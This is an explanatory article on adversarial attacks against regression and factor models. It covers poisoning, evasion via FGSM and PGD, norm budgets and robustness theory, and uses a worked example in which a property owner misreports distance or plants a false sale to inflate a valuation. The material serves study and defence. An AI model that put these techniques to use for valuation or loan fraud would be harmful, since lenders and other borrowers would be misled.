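# Adversarial attacks on regression and factor-identification models

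## Regression, factor identification and the attacker's options

A regression model uses known quantities about a case, called features, to estimate an unknown number, called the response, such as a sale price, a drug dose or the interest rate on a loan. Factor-identification models are related methods for finding which variables, or which hidden factors behind them, account for the patterns in a table of data. An adversarial attack on either kind of model is a deliberate change to data that makes the output wrong in a way that suits the attacker. An attacker may be able to do this by misreporting an input or slipping a few false records into the data used to fit the model, without breaking into any software.

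Research on these attacks began mostly with classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004 and the first effective general method for fooling linear models and neural networks to 2013. Regression received less attention, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) still described its resistance to corrupted training data as little studied. Regulators have taken an interest in at least one application of regression. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), a rule that six US agencies issued, effective October 1, 2025, requires mortgage lenders who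 use computerized home valuations to have controls that "protect against the manipulation of data". The rule leaves the choice of controls largely to the lenders.

### Three ways to fit a linear model

A linear regression model multiplies each feature by a weight, called its coefficient, and adds up the results:

$$\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant. To fit the model, an analyst takes $n$ training records with known responses $y_i$ and looks for the coefficients that bring the predictions close to them. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, put the standard methods into one formula:

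$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_i + b - y_i\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The first term is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between predicted and true numbers. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The methods differ in the penalty:

- ordinary least squares has none, so $\Omega(w) = 0$;
- ridge regression uses $\Omega(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$;
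- LASSO uses $\Omega(w) = \lVert w\rVert_1$.

The double bars stand for norms, which measure the size of a vector. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. For the vector (3, −4), the three norms are 7, 5 and 4.

The choice between ridge and LASSO changes what the analyst gets back. The ridge penalty flattens out near zero, so ridge regression shrinks coefficients but rarely removes one. The LASSO penalty keeps the same slope all the way to zero. If moving a feature's coefficient away from zero would lower the error more slowly than it raises the penalty, LASSO sets that coefficient to exactly zero. The analyst then treats the remaining features as the selected variables.

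MSE comes in squared units (squared pounds, for house prices), which makes it hard to judge alone. R-squared removes the units by comparing the model with a rival that always predicts the average response $\bar y$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The score can fall below 0 on records outside the training data.

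### Hidden factors, and the difference between predicting and explaining

Other methods work on a table of features with no response column. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few perpendicular directions along which the records vary most and gives each record's position along them. In housing data, the first direction might combine floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, and most people would label it "size".

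Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table $V$ with no negative entries as a product $WH$ of two smaller tables that also have no negative entries. Each row of $H$ describes one hidden factor by its weight on each column of $V$, and each row of $W$ gives the amounts of those factors in one record. If $V$ holds word counts for a thousand documents, the factors often look like topics.

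Factor analysis assumes the statistical model $x = \mu + \Lambda f + e$, where $\mu$ contains the feature means. Each feature is its mean plus a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors $f$ and its own noise $e$. The method estimates the weights $\Lambda$, called loadings, and the part of each feature's variance that the factors don't explain. Unlike PCA, it separates variation that features share from variation specific to one feature.

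People use PCA, NMF and factor analysis largely to explain data, though the factors often feed a later prediction. Linear regression is used for both explanation and prediction. A lender wants a property's predicted price, while an economist may care only about the sign and size of the coefficient on distance to the nearest station. Li (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Algorithms*, lists what an attacker can gain by changing a coefficient: shrinking it makes a relevant variable look irrelevant, enlarging it inflates the variable's importance, and flipping its sign reverses the apparent relationship.

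An attack on the explanation can leave the predictions nearly intact. Suppose floor area and number of rooms are almost perfectly correlated in a dataset. A model that puts all the weight on area will then predict almost the same prices as one that puts it all on rooms. An attacker could therefore shift the weight from one feature to the other with little change in MSE, and anyone monitoring only prediction error would miss it.

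### What an attacker can touch, know and want

In a prediction-time attack, the attacker changes one new input to a fitted model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model is fitted, which allows more options. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish between attackers who control only the responses, only the features, or both. An attacker may also add false records or withhold genuine ones.

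Researchers disagree about how much of the training data an attacker could plausibly control. If $p$ false records join $n$ genuine ones, the poisoning rate is $p/(n+p)$. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier studies rarely went above 20%, since an attacker can usually corrupt only a small fraction of the data sources, such as the participants in a crowdsourced dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that much industrial data comes from near-identical sensors made by a handful of suppliers. Someone who can compromise one such device can compromise many with little extra effort, and may prefer to alter many records slightly, because a defender who notices the attack can throw away the whole training set. Both positions seem right for their own cases. An attacker might be able to corrupt a fifth of the identical thermometers in a factory without much difficulty, but would find it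 very difficult to fake a fifth of a county's property sales.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the method and the fitted model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and commonly hold a similar dataset and fit a substitute model to it. Papers use these labels differently. Jagielski and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has a substitute dataset and also knows the features and the learning algorithm, which Vassilev and colleagues would call gray-box. Much of the theory assumes white-box knowledge. This is unrealistic for most real attackers, but it shows how much damage an attack can do in the worst case, and a defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against a poorly informed one.

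An availability or indiscriminate attack increases errors everywhere, which makes the model useless to its owner. An integrity or targeted attack distorts the predictions for a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. Some attackers also care about the direction of the error, such as a seller who wants a house overvalued. Changing the model's explanation is a separate goal, which general taxonomies of attacks tend to omit because a classifier's owner mostly wants the label.

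### Attack budgets

An attacker with no limits could make any model give any answer, so studies fix an attack budget. For poisoning, the budget is usually a number of records, whose values must stay within the range of the genuine data. For a changed input, it is usually a limit on the norm of the change. The attacker may replace $x$ by $x + \delta$ provided that $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted size. Li similarly limits a false training record by capping the ℓ2 norm of its features and response taken together.

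Norms came into the field from image recognition, where a numerically small change to the pixels is also invisible. But in tabular data, a small change can matter a great deal. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, points out that switching one entry from "employed" to "unemployed" counts as a minimal change but completely changes the meaning of a loan application. The attacker cannot change some entries, such as a date of birth. Other entries must agree with each other. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. A norm also depends on units, so researchers normally rescale every feature to a common range before calculating it.

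Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, instead require the altered record to keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original, which means that the angle between the two vectors must stay small. This limit also has a gap, because doubling every number in a record leaves the angle at zero. The rule alone would therefore let an attacker double a house's floor area, number of rooms and distance to the station.

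### The two-level problem

A poisoning attacker has to plan one move ahead. False records do their damage only through the model that the analyst later fits to them, so the attacker must anticipate the fit. Write $D$ for the genuine records, $P$ for the attacker's records and $\Phi$ for everything the budget allows:

$$\max_{P \,\in\, \Phi}\; A\big(w^*(P)\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_{w}\, L(D \cup P,\, w)$$

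The right-hand part is the analyst's ordinary fitting, where $L$ is the training objective given earlier and $w$ now includes the constant $b$. The left-hand part is the attacker's search for the records that maximize the damage $A$ after fitting. The same structure applies to every goal, since $A$ can be the MSE on a set of clean records, the error on three particular houses, or the negative of one coefficient's size. If the attacker edits or deletes genuine records, the altered dataset replaces $D \cup P$.

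Problems of this form are hard in general because each trial set of records requires refitting the model. Linear regression is easier because the attacker can calculate how the coefficients respond to a small change in a false record, using the fact that the gradient of $L$ must be zero at the fitted coefficients both before and after the change. Jagielski and colleagues use this to repeatedly adjust each false record in the direction that increases the damage, refitting the model as they go. This search may not find the most damaging records, so the damage it achieves is a lower bound on what the budget permits.

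### Three attacks on one house-price model

Benfield and colleagues describe a surveyor who values houses with a prediction model, and two houses that differ only in location: one stands 1 km from the station and gets a valuation of £500,000, the other stands 4 km away and gets less. To put numbers on the rest, suppose the surveyor fits least squares to four past sales at 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, with prices of £500,000, £480,000, £460,000 and £440,000. The fit is perfect (MSE 0, R-squared 1), and in thousands of pounds it reads

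$$\text{price} = 520 - 20 \times \text{km}$$

In a prediction-time attack, the owner of the house at 4 km tells the surveyor that the distance is 3 km, which raises the valuation from £440,000 to £460,000. A claim of 0 km would raise it to £520,000, but the surveyor would spot it, which is why the attack has a budget. The model doesn't change, and every other valuation stays correct. Small changes can also have large effects on real data. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports a test on 20,640 records of Californian house values, using a linear regression that returns a probability distribution for each prediction. At the lower of two attack strengths, the typical gap between the predicted mean and the value the attacker wanted fell from 2.27 to 0.36.

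In a poisoning attack, somebody enters a false sale before the surveyor fits the model, recording a house 5 km from the station as sold for £520,000. Least squares on the five records now gives a flat line at £480,000 for every house. On the four genuine sales, the MSE rises from 0 to 600, a typical error of about £24,500, and R-squared drops to −0.2, so the model does worse than quoting the average genuine price. The owner at 4 km gains £40,000 without lying about the house. One false record in five is a poisoning rate of 20%, the top of the usual range. Jagielski and colleagues' experiments use a much larger house-price dataset, with 1,460 houses and 81 features.

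The same false sale also distorts the model's explanation of prices by changing the apparent effect of distance from the station. The coefficient on distance is now exactly zero, and LASSO would drop the variable. If the attacker raises the false price to £540,000, the coefficient becomes +4, and an analyst would report that buyers pay £4,000 extra for each kilometre away from the station. Someone campaigning against a new railway line might want that finding and have no interest in any individual valuation.

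The false sale at £520,000 lies £100,000 above the original line. An honest typing error of the same size can be far less harmful. If it falls at 2.5 km, in the middle of the genuine distances, the refitted model raises every valuation by £20,000 but leaves the coefficient for distance from the station at −20. The false sale does more harm because it sits at the edge of the data, where a record has more influence on the slope (statisticians call this leverage). An honest error might fall there by chance, but an attacker can choose that position deliberately.

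Random noise is weaker for a similar reason. When many entries carry small independent errors, some push the prediction up and others push it down, so much of the effect cancels. An attacker with the same budget picks the sign of each change so that they all push the prediction in the same direction. Testing with random noise therefore provides little information about the worst case.

Statisticians have long had regression methods that resist outliers, mostly by looking for records far from the rest, but Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker can avoid looking like an outlier. They draw false records from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the genuine data. However, they then move the features and the response to the ends of their permitted ranges, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that a filter for extreme values can catch such records. The latter group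 designs its attacks to maximize damage while minimizing the risk of detection.

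## Why numeric predictions are as fragile as class labels

The owner who lied by 1 km gained £20,000 because the surveyor's model had a coefficient of −20 (in thousands of pounds per kilometre) on distance. A real valuation model has dozens of features, and an attacker who can change each one slightly can add up many small effects. For a linear model, simple algebra gives the largest possible sum. The same quantity determines how easily an attacker can flip a linear classifier's label.

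### The largest shift a budget allows

Changing an input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes a linear prediction by

$$w^\top\delta = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_d\delta_d$$

The original feature values have dropped out, so a given change shifts the prediction for every house by the same amount. How large the sum can get depends on the norm that limits the attacker:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the coefficient is positive and downwards where it is negative, and the prediction shifts by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$.
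- Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker does best by moving each feature in proportion to its coefficient, for a shift of $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$.
- Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest coefficient, for a shift of $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$.

One formula covers all three:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} |w^\top\delta| = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q = 1$$

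If a change to the input has a $p$-norm of at most $\varepsilon$, Hölder's inequality guarantees that it shifts a linear model's prediction by at most $\varepsilon$ times the $q$-norm of the coefficients, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. If the coefficients are (3, −4) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the largest shifts are 0.7 for $p = \infty$, 0.5 for $p = 2$ and 0.4 for $p = 1$.

The effect on the squared error depends also on how wrong the prediction already was. Let $r = y - \hat y$ be the gap before the attack, called the residual. The attacker can add any amount between $-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q$ and $+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q$ to the prediction, and the error grows most when the prediction moves further from the truth. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the worst case is

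$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q\,|r| + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_q^2$$

The middle term means that bad predictions suffer more than good ones. With a budget of 1 km in the house-price model, the squared error of a perfect valuation rises from 0 to 400, while that of a valuation already £10,000 out rises from 100 to 900. (This expression is convex in the coefficients, so an analyst can also fit a model by minimizing it directly.)

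To get the middle term, the attacker has to know whether the model's prediction is too high or too low, which requires some knowledge of the true price. An attacker who picks the direction at random gains and loses that term equally often, so the average error is $r^2 + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_q^2$. Ribeiro and Schön show that the worst-case error, averaged over many cases, is between 1 and 2 times the average of this quantity, so knowing the right direction at most doubles the average error an attacker can cause. Anyone who knows a linear model's ordinary error and the norm of its coefficients therefore has a good estimate of its vulnerability without running an attack.

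### Why random noise hides the problem

Suppose a model has 100 features, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and an attacker can move each feature by 0.05. Each move changes the prediction by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the attacker makes all the changes push the prediction in the same direction, it shifts by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each movement. The average shift is zero. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the standard deviation of the total is √100 × 0.005 = 0.05, a tenth of the aligned shift. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of features $d$, while the standard deviation of the random shift grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so their ratio is $\sqrt d$, which would be 100 with 10,000 features.

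Even if an analyst tried 1,000 random sign patterns on the 100-feature model, the largest shift they found would typically be about 0.17, a third of the true maximum.

The full factor of $\sqrt d$ applies only when the coefficients are all the same size. In general the ratio is $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$, which falls to 1 when only one coefficient is nonzero. A LASSO model that keeps five features has a ratio of at most √5, or about 2.2.

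*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the aligned sum to explain why image classifiers fail. Even a linear score is vulnerable if the image has enough pixels, because thousands of invisible changes to pixels can add up to one big change in the score. Researchers had previously suspected that the extreme non-linearity of neural networks was to blame. The paper's fast attack on neural networks applies the ℓ∞ rule above, with the gradient of the training error in place of the coefficients.

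### Margins and tolerances

A linear classifier computes the same score as a regression model, $w^\top x + b$, and assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The distance of the score from zero is the margin. The label stays the same until the shift exceeds the margin, so the smallest change that can flip it has size

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert_q}$$

In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) derive the same ratio as an approximation for non-linear classifiers, again with a gradient in place of $w$. The ratio can be small even when a classifier is accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the original images wrong, and 99% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

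Any change in a regression model's score changes its output, whereas a classifier's score can move without changing the label. As Balda and colleagues put it, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." A regression attacker who simply wants a large error can also usually push the prediction in either direction, whereas pushing a classifier's score away from the decision boundary only makes its label more secure.

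To compare the two kinds of model, somebody has to decide how large a shift counts as wrong. Call this tolerance $\tau$. The smallest change that moves a linear prediction by $\tau$ has size

$$\frac{\tau}{\lVert w\rVert_q}$$

This is the classifier's formula with the tolerance in place of the margin. In the 100-feature model, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is 10, so changing each feature by 0.05 can shift the prediction by 0.5, which is the full tolerance. The same change can bring a classifier with the same coefficients and a margin of 0.5 to its decision boundary.

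### How far the comparison holds

The shared formula shows that predicting a number instead of a label doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show that attacks damage both kinds of prediction equally. Classification error is a share of cases and MSE is in squared units, so no rise in MSE can be matched to a jump in classification error from 1.6% to 99%.

The tolerance $\tau$ is also a choice, and halving it makes the same model look twice as fragile. A reasonable starting point is the model's own typical error, because people who use the predictions already accept errors of that size. But this tolerance would be too large if small shifts have serious consequences.

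Linear regression and classification also fail differently as the attacker's budget grows. A classifier's cases have different margins, so the ones near the boundary flip first and the error rate climbs gradually. In a linear regression, the attacker can move every prediction by the same maximum amount, so none leaves the tolerance until the budget exceeds $\tau/\lVert w\rVert_q$, after which any of them can. The classifier may therefore look worse than the regression model at a small budget but better at a larger one.

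Whether a shift harms anybody depends on how people use the number. Suppose the owner of the £440,000 house at 4 km wants to borrow £360,000, and the lender caps loans at 80% of the valuation. The owner needs a valuation of £450,000, so a shift of £10,000 secures the loan and anything smaller achieves nothing. The lender's rule turns the valuation into a classifier with a margin of £10,000, and the owner would have to misstate the distance by at least half a kilometre to get the loan. Other uses have no threshold. If a doctor sets a dose in proportion to a predicted requirement, each small shift changes the dose a little, and whether that matters is a medical question.

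### Extra features: what helps and what harms

Fragility depends on the norm of the coefficients. Having more features may make that norm larger, but the effect depends heavily on the attacker's budget.

A model that estimates a room's temperature by averaging $m$ thermometers gives each reading a coefficient of $1/m$. Independent errors average out as $m$ grows, but an attacker who can raise every reading by $\varepsilon$ (an ℓ∞ budget) raises the average by $\varepsilon$ however many thermometers there are. If the attacker's changes are instead limited to a total Euclidean length of $\varepsilon$ (an ℓ2 budget), the average shifts by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$, so extra thermometers help.

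Ribeiro and Schön study what happens when the number of features $m$ exceeds the number of training records $n$. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then reproduce the training data perfectly, and the authors follow the common practice of taking the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, called the minimum-norm solution. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, its squared length is approximately

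$$\lVert\hat w\rVert_2^2 \approx \frac{\lVert w_0\rVert_2^2}{m/n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m/n - 1}$$

where $w_0$ contains the true coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the responses. Both terms shrink as $m$ grows. The table applies their formulas to one of their simulated settings, with $\lVert w_0\rVert_2^2 = 2$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and an ℓ2 budget of 2. The last column gives the lower and upper bounds on the worst-case error.

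| Features per record | Ordinary squared error | Squared length of coefficients | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14 to 24 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 54 to 96 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 11 to 21 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 4 to 8 |

Ordinary and worst-case errors are both very high when there are nearly as many features as records, because the model needs large coefficients to fit the noise. Adding features past that point makes the model more robust, and with ten features per record it has by far the lowest worst-case error. However, its ordinary error is then 2.9, barely better than the 3.0 it would get by always predicting the average, so it resists attack mostly because it hardly responds to its inputs.

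A second simulation by Ribeiro and Schön avoids this problem. They generated data from 20 hidden factors and made each feature a noisy reading of those factors, so extra features gave the model more information about them. They fitted the model to 200 records. The ordinary error and the worst-case error under ℓ2 attacks both kept falling as the number of features grew past 200. This is better evidence that a larger model can help, although only against ℓ2 attacks.

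The effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which the minimum-norm solution does little to reduce. This solution spreads its weight thinly over many features, and such a vector can have an ℓ1 norm up to $\sqrt m$ times its ℓ2 norm. The ratio came close to that maximum in the simulations. Ribeiro and Schön didn't prove that it must, because their general growth rate for the ℓ1 norm relies on a conjecture about random projections, which they checked numerically.

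The most alarming example is the thermometer average in different units. Each feature is $(y + \text{noise})/\sqrt m$, and the best model gives every feature a coefficient of $1/\sqrt m$. As $m$ grows, the model's ordinary error of $1/m$ vanishes, but $\lVert w\rVert_1 = \sqrt m$ grows without limit, so the model becomes more accurate and more fragile. With 10,000 features the squared error is 0.0001, yet an attacker who moves each feature by 0.1 shifts the prediction by 10, which is 10 standard deviations of the response.

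The division by $\sqrt m$ produces this result. With 10,000 features, each one has a typical size of about 0.014, so a change of 0.1 is seven times the size of the feature. With the original thermometers, the same attacker would shift the prediction by only 0.1. Ribeiro and Schön describe this as a mismatch between the attack's norm and the way the inputs scale, and they observe that it appears, often unstated, in influential papers on adversarial examples. When they rescaled the features in the 20-factor simulation to keep the largest entry about constant, the ℓ∞ worst-case error stayed roughly flat as they added features, but when they kept the Euclidean length constant instead, the error grew in proportion to the number of features. So before blaming the number of features, an analyst should ask whether a real attacker could still change each feature by the same amount as the features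 multiply and shrink.

### Models that fit the noise

Even the benefit against ℓ2 attacks has limits when the responses are noisy. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) examines benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new inputs. This can happen when strong features carry most of the signal and a very large number of weak ones absorb the noise. As the number of records grows, the model's ordinary error, apart from unavoidable noise, goes to zero, but Hao and Zhang prove that its worst-case error under any fixed ℓ2 budget goes to infinity unless the noise is very small.

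Weak features vary little, so they need large coefficients to reproduce the noise in the training responses. On a normal input their effects mostly cancel out, but an attacker can line them up. The noise adds roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{\text{total variance of the weak features}}$$

to $\lVert\hat w\rVert_2^2$. This explains why the two papers reach such different conclusions. In the table above, each new feature brings its full variance, the denominator grows with $m$, and the coefficients shrink. In Hao and Zhang's setting, the denominator grows too slowly to keep up with $n$. If the responses contain no noise, the problem disappears, because the minimum-norm fit is then a projection of the true coefficients and can't be longer than they are. Adding a ridge penalty doesn't rescue the noisy case. Under some further conditions, Hao and Zhang show that no single strength of penalty makes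 both the ordinary and the worst-case error small.

The formula also implies that collecting more records can make a model easier to attack if the total variance of the features stays fixed. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, find the same effect well beyond linear models. They prove that when the true relationship can be any reasonably smooth function, every method that reproduces the training responses exactly has an extra term in its worst-case error. Up to a constant, this term equals the average of the largest squared noise among the training records within the attacker's reach.

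Suppose one house in the training data sold for far too high a price because the buyer was the seller's business partner. A model that fits the data exactly will predict that price for any house with the same description, so the owner of a similar house can get it by slightly altering the details to match. As the training set grows, more such houses come within reach, and the largest error among them increases. The largest of 10 normally distributed errors is typically about 1.8 standard deviations in size, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.4. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A method that fits the training responses only loosely can avoid it, which is a good reason not to aim for zero training error when someone may tamper with the inputs.

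### Predicting several numbers at once

Some models predict several responses together, such as next quarter's profits at three companies. Analysts often tie the predictions to each other during fitting, since this tends to improve accuracy when the same underlying causes affect all the responses. The research proposal *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?* (Choi, 2025) suggested that the tied model might be more accurate but easier to attack.

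A linear model of this kind is a matrix $M$ with one row of coefficients per response. We can measure the total shift in the predictions by the Euclidean length of the vector of changes. The largest shift an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ allows is then $\varepsilon$ times the spectral norm of $M$, which is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Suppose two responses have coefficient rows of length 5. If the rows are identical, the same change to the input moves both predictions as far as possible, and the spectral norm is 5√2, about 7.1. If the rows are perpendicular, a change that moves one prediction as far as possible does not affect the other, and the norm is 5. Responses that depend on the same features in the same way are therefore easier to attack together. Balda and colleagues obtain the equivalent result for non-linear models, and note that finding the exact worst case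 under an ℓ∞ budget is computationally intractable in general.

In *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression*, Choi and Alfeld study regression that limits the rank of $M$, which forces all the predictions to depend on a few shared combinations of the features. They conclude that if the analyst minimizes MSE and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, the rank limit has no effect on the largest shift the attacker can cause. If the analyst gives the responses different weights, or the attacker can move some features more easily than others, their bounds allow the rank limit to increase or decrease that shift by a large amount. The bounds depend on condition numbers, which measure how uneven the weights and the attacker's limits are.

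Their proof of the "no effect" result assumes that limiting the rank deletes the smaller components of $M$ and keeps the largest. This holds if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the first response is 10 times a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the second equals an independent feature with a standard deviation of 1. A rank-one model will fit the second response, which varies far more, instead of the first. The largest shift then falls from $10\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

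The rank limit can't increase the largest shift, as long as the analyst measures the damage with the same weights used in fitting. The best rank-limited model scales the full model's predictions by those weights and projects them onto fewer directions, and a projection never makes a vector longer. So Choi's suspicion about tying the predictions together appears to be wrong, at least for reduced-rank regression. Choi and Alfeld leave other ways of tying them together to future work.

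## Attacks on neural-network regressors at prediction time

A given change in a feature shifts a linear model's prediction by the same amount for every house, but its effect on a neural network's prediction can differ between houses. An extra 100 metres from the station might lower one valuation by £5,000 and leave another unchanged. An attacker therefore needs the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ at the particular input $x$ under attack, which lists how fast the prediction $f(x)$ changes with each feature. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training a network, can also compute this gradient.

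### One step, then many

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues designed for image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), carries over to regression with only a change of error function:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,(f(x)-y)^2\big)$$

This is the exact worst case for a linear model under an ℓ∞ budget, but an approximation for a network, because the network's slopes can change as the input moves.

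Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(q+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(q)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,(f(x^{(q)})-y)^2\big)\Big)$$

The projection clips any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction, and later steps can move it away from the limit if the slope changes sign.

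In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) ran both attacks with these settings on networks with a single hidden layer. They normalized the features, tested six prediction targets and retrained each network six times. The table gives the average MSE of the undefended networks.

| Target | No attack | One step | Ten steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
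| Boston house prices ($1,000s) | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 3.3 times |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 1.1 times |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 5.5 times |
| Malware risk score (0 to 1) | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 4.8 times |
| Ship's compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 51 times |
| Ship's turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 95 times |

The typical error on a Boston house price rose from about $3,800 to $7,000. Except on the malware data, ten attack steps raised the error little more than one step did, probably because such shallow networks are close to linear within the perturbation budget.

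The last column doesn't reliably show how fragile each network was. The murder predictions look robust only because they were already inaccurate before the attack. The same network had a clean MSE of 295 when Nguyen and Raff trained it with an error function less sensitive to outliers. The ship networks were also inaccurate. The compressor coefficient varies only between 0.95 and 1 in that dataset, so always predicting the average would have beaten the network's typical error of 0.018. Still, the attack raised that error to 0.13, more than twice the coefficient's range.

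Nguyen and Raff assume that the true response stays the same when the features change, but acknowledge that this isn't strictly correct. If an attacker raises the average number of rooms in a district, house prices there should be a little higher. Some of the extra "error" may therefore be the network responding correctly to the changed features.

### When the squared error gives no direction

The gradient of the squared error is

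$$\nabla_x\,(f(x)-y)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

An attacker often doesn't know the true response $y$, such as the price a house will sell for. Substituting the model's own prediction, $y = f(x)$, makes the first factor of the gradient zero, so FGSM returns the original input unchanged. Balda and colleagues avoid this by first moving to a random point inside the budget. The prediction there differs slightly from $f(x)$, and the next gradient step moves it further in the same direction. For a model with one output, the random start therefore amounts to choosing at random whether to raise or lower the prediction.

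A simpler attack optimizes the output directly instead of the squared error. The attacker computes $\nabla f(x)$ once, tries both $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x))$ and $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x))$, and keeps whichever moves the prediction further from the reference value. The multi-step version runs PGD twice, once to maximize $f$ and once to minimize it.

An attacker who knows the true response can still benefit from trying both to raise and to lower the prediction. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x + x^2$, the input is $x = 0$, the true response is 0.01 and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The prediction is 0, slightly too low, so an attacker who follows the squared-error gradient lowers it further. Moving to $x = -0.5$ gives a prediction of −0.25 and an error of 0.26, while moving to $x = 0.5$ gives a prediction of 0.75 and an error of 0.74.

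Some attackers only need to push the prediction up or down. *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* considers an insurer that estimates clients' body mass index from photographs and uses it to set their coverage. An applicant would presumably want a lower estimate, and so would minimize the model's prediction $f(x)$. An attacker who wants a specific value $t$ can instead minimize $(f(x)-t)^2$, which is zero only when the prediction equals $t$.

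A model's design can also make its gradients uninformative. Nguyen and Raff's malware network squeezes its output into the range 0 to 1 with a function that is almost flat at both ends, so the gradient may be close to zero when the score is near 0 or 1. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) warns that uninformative gradients can make a model look robust when the attack has only failed to find a direction in which to change the input. For models whose predictions vary randomly from run to run, the paper recommends attacking the average prediction.

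### Several outputs at once

A network with several outputs has a gradient for each one. Stacked as rows, they form the Jacobian matrix $J(x)$, and a small change $\delta$ to the input moves the outputs by about $J\delta$. The squared error is then approximately

$$\lVert f(x)-y\rVert_2^2 + 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)^\top J\delta + \lVert J\delta\rVert_2^2$$

If the attacker substitutes $f(x)$ for $y$, the first two terms vanish but the third survives. Balda and colleagues maximize the third term, and under an ℓ2 budget the answer is

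$$\delta^* = \pm\,\varepsilon\,v_1$$

where $v_1$ is the leading right singular vector of $J$, the unit-length change to the input that moves the outputs furthest.

Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs, with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the budget is 0.1. Following the first output's gradient moves the outputs by 0.32 and 0.19, a total distance of 0.37. Following the leading singular vector, which points equally along both inputs, moves the first output less but increases the total distance to 0.40, because each output moves by 0.28.

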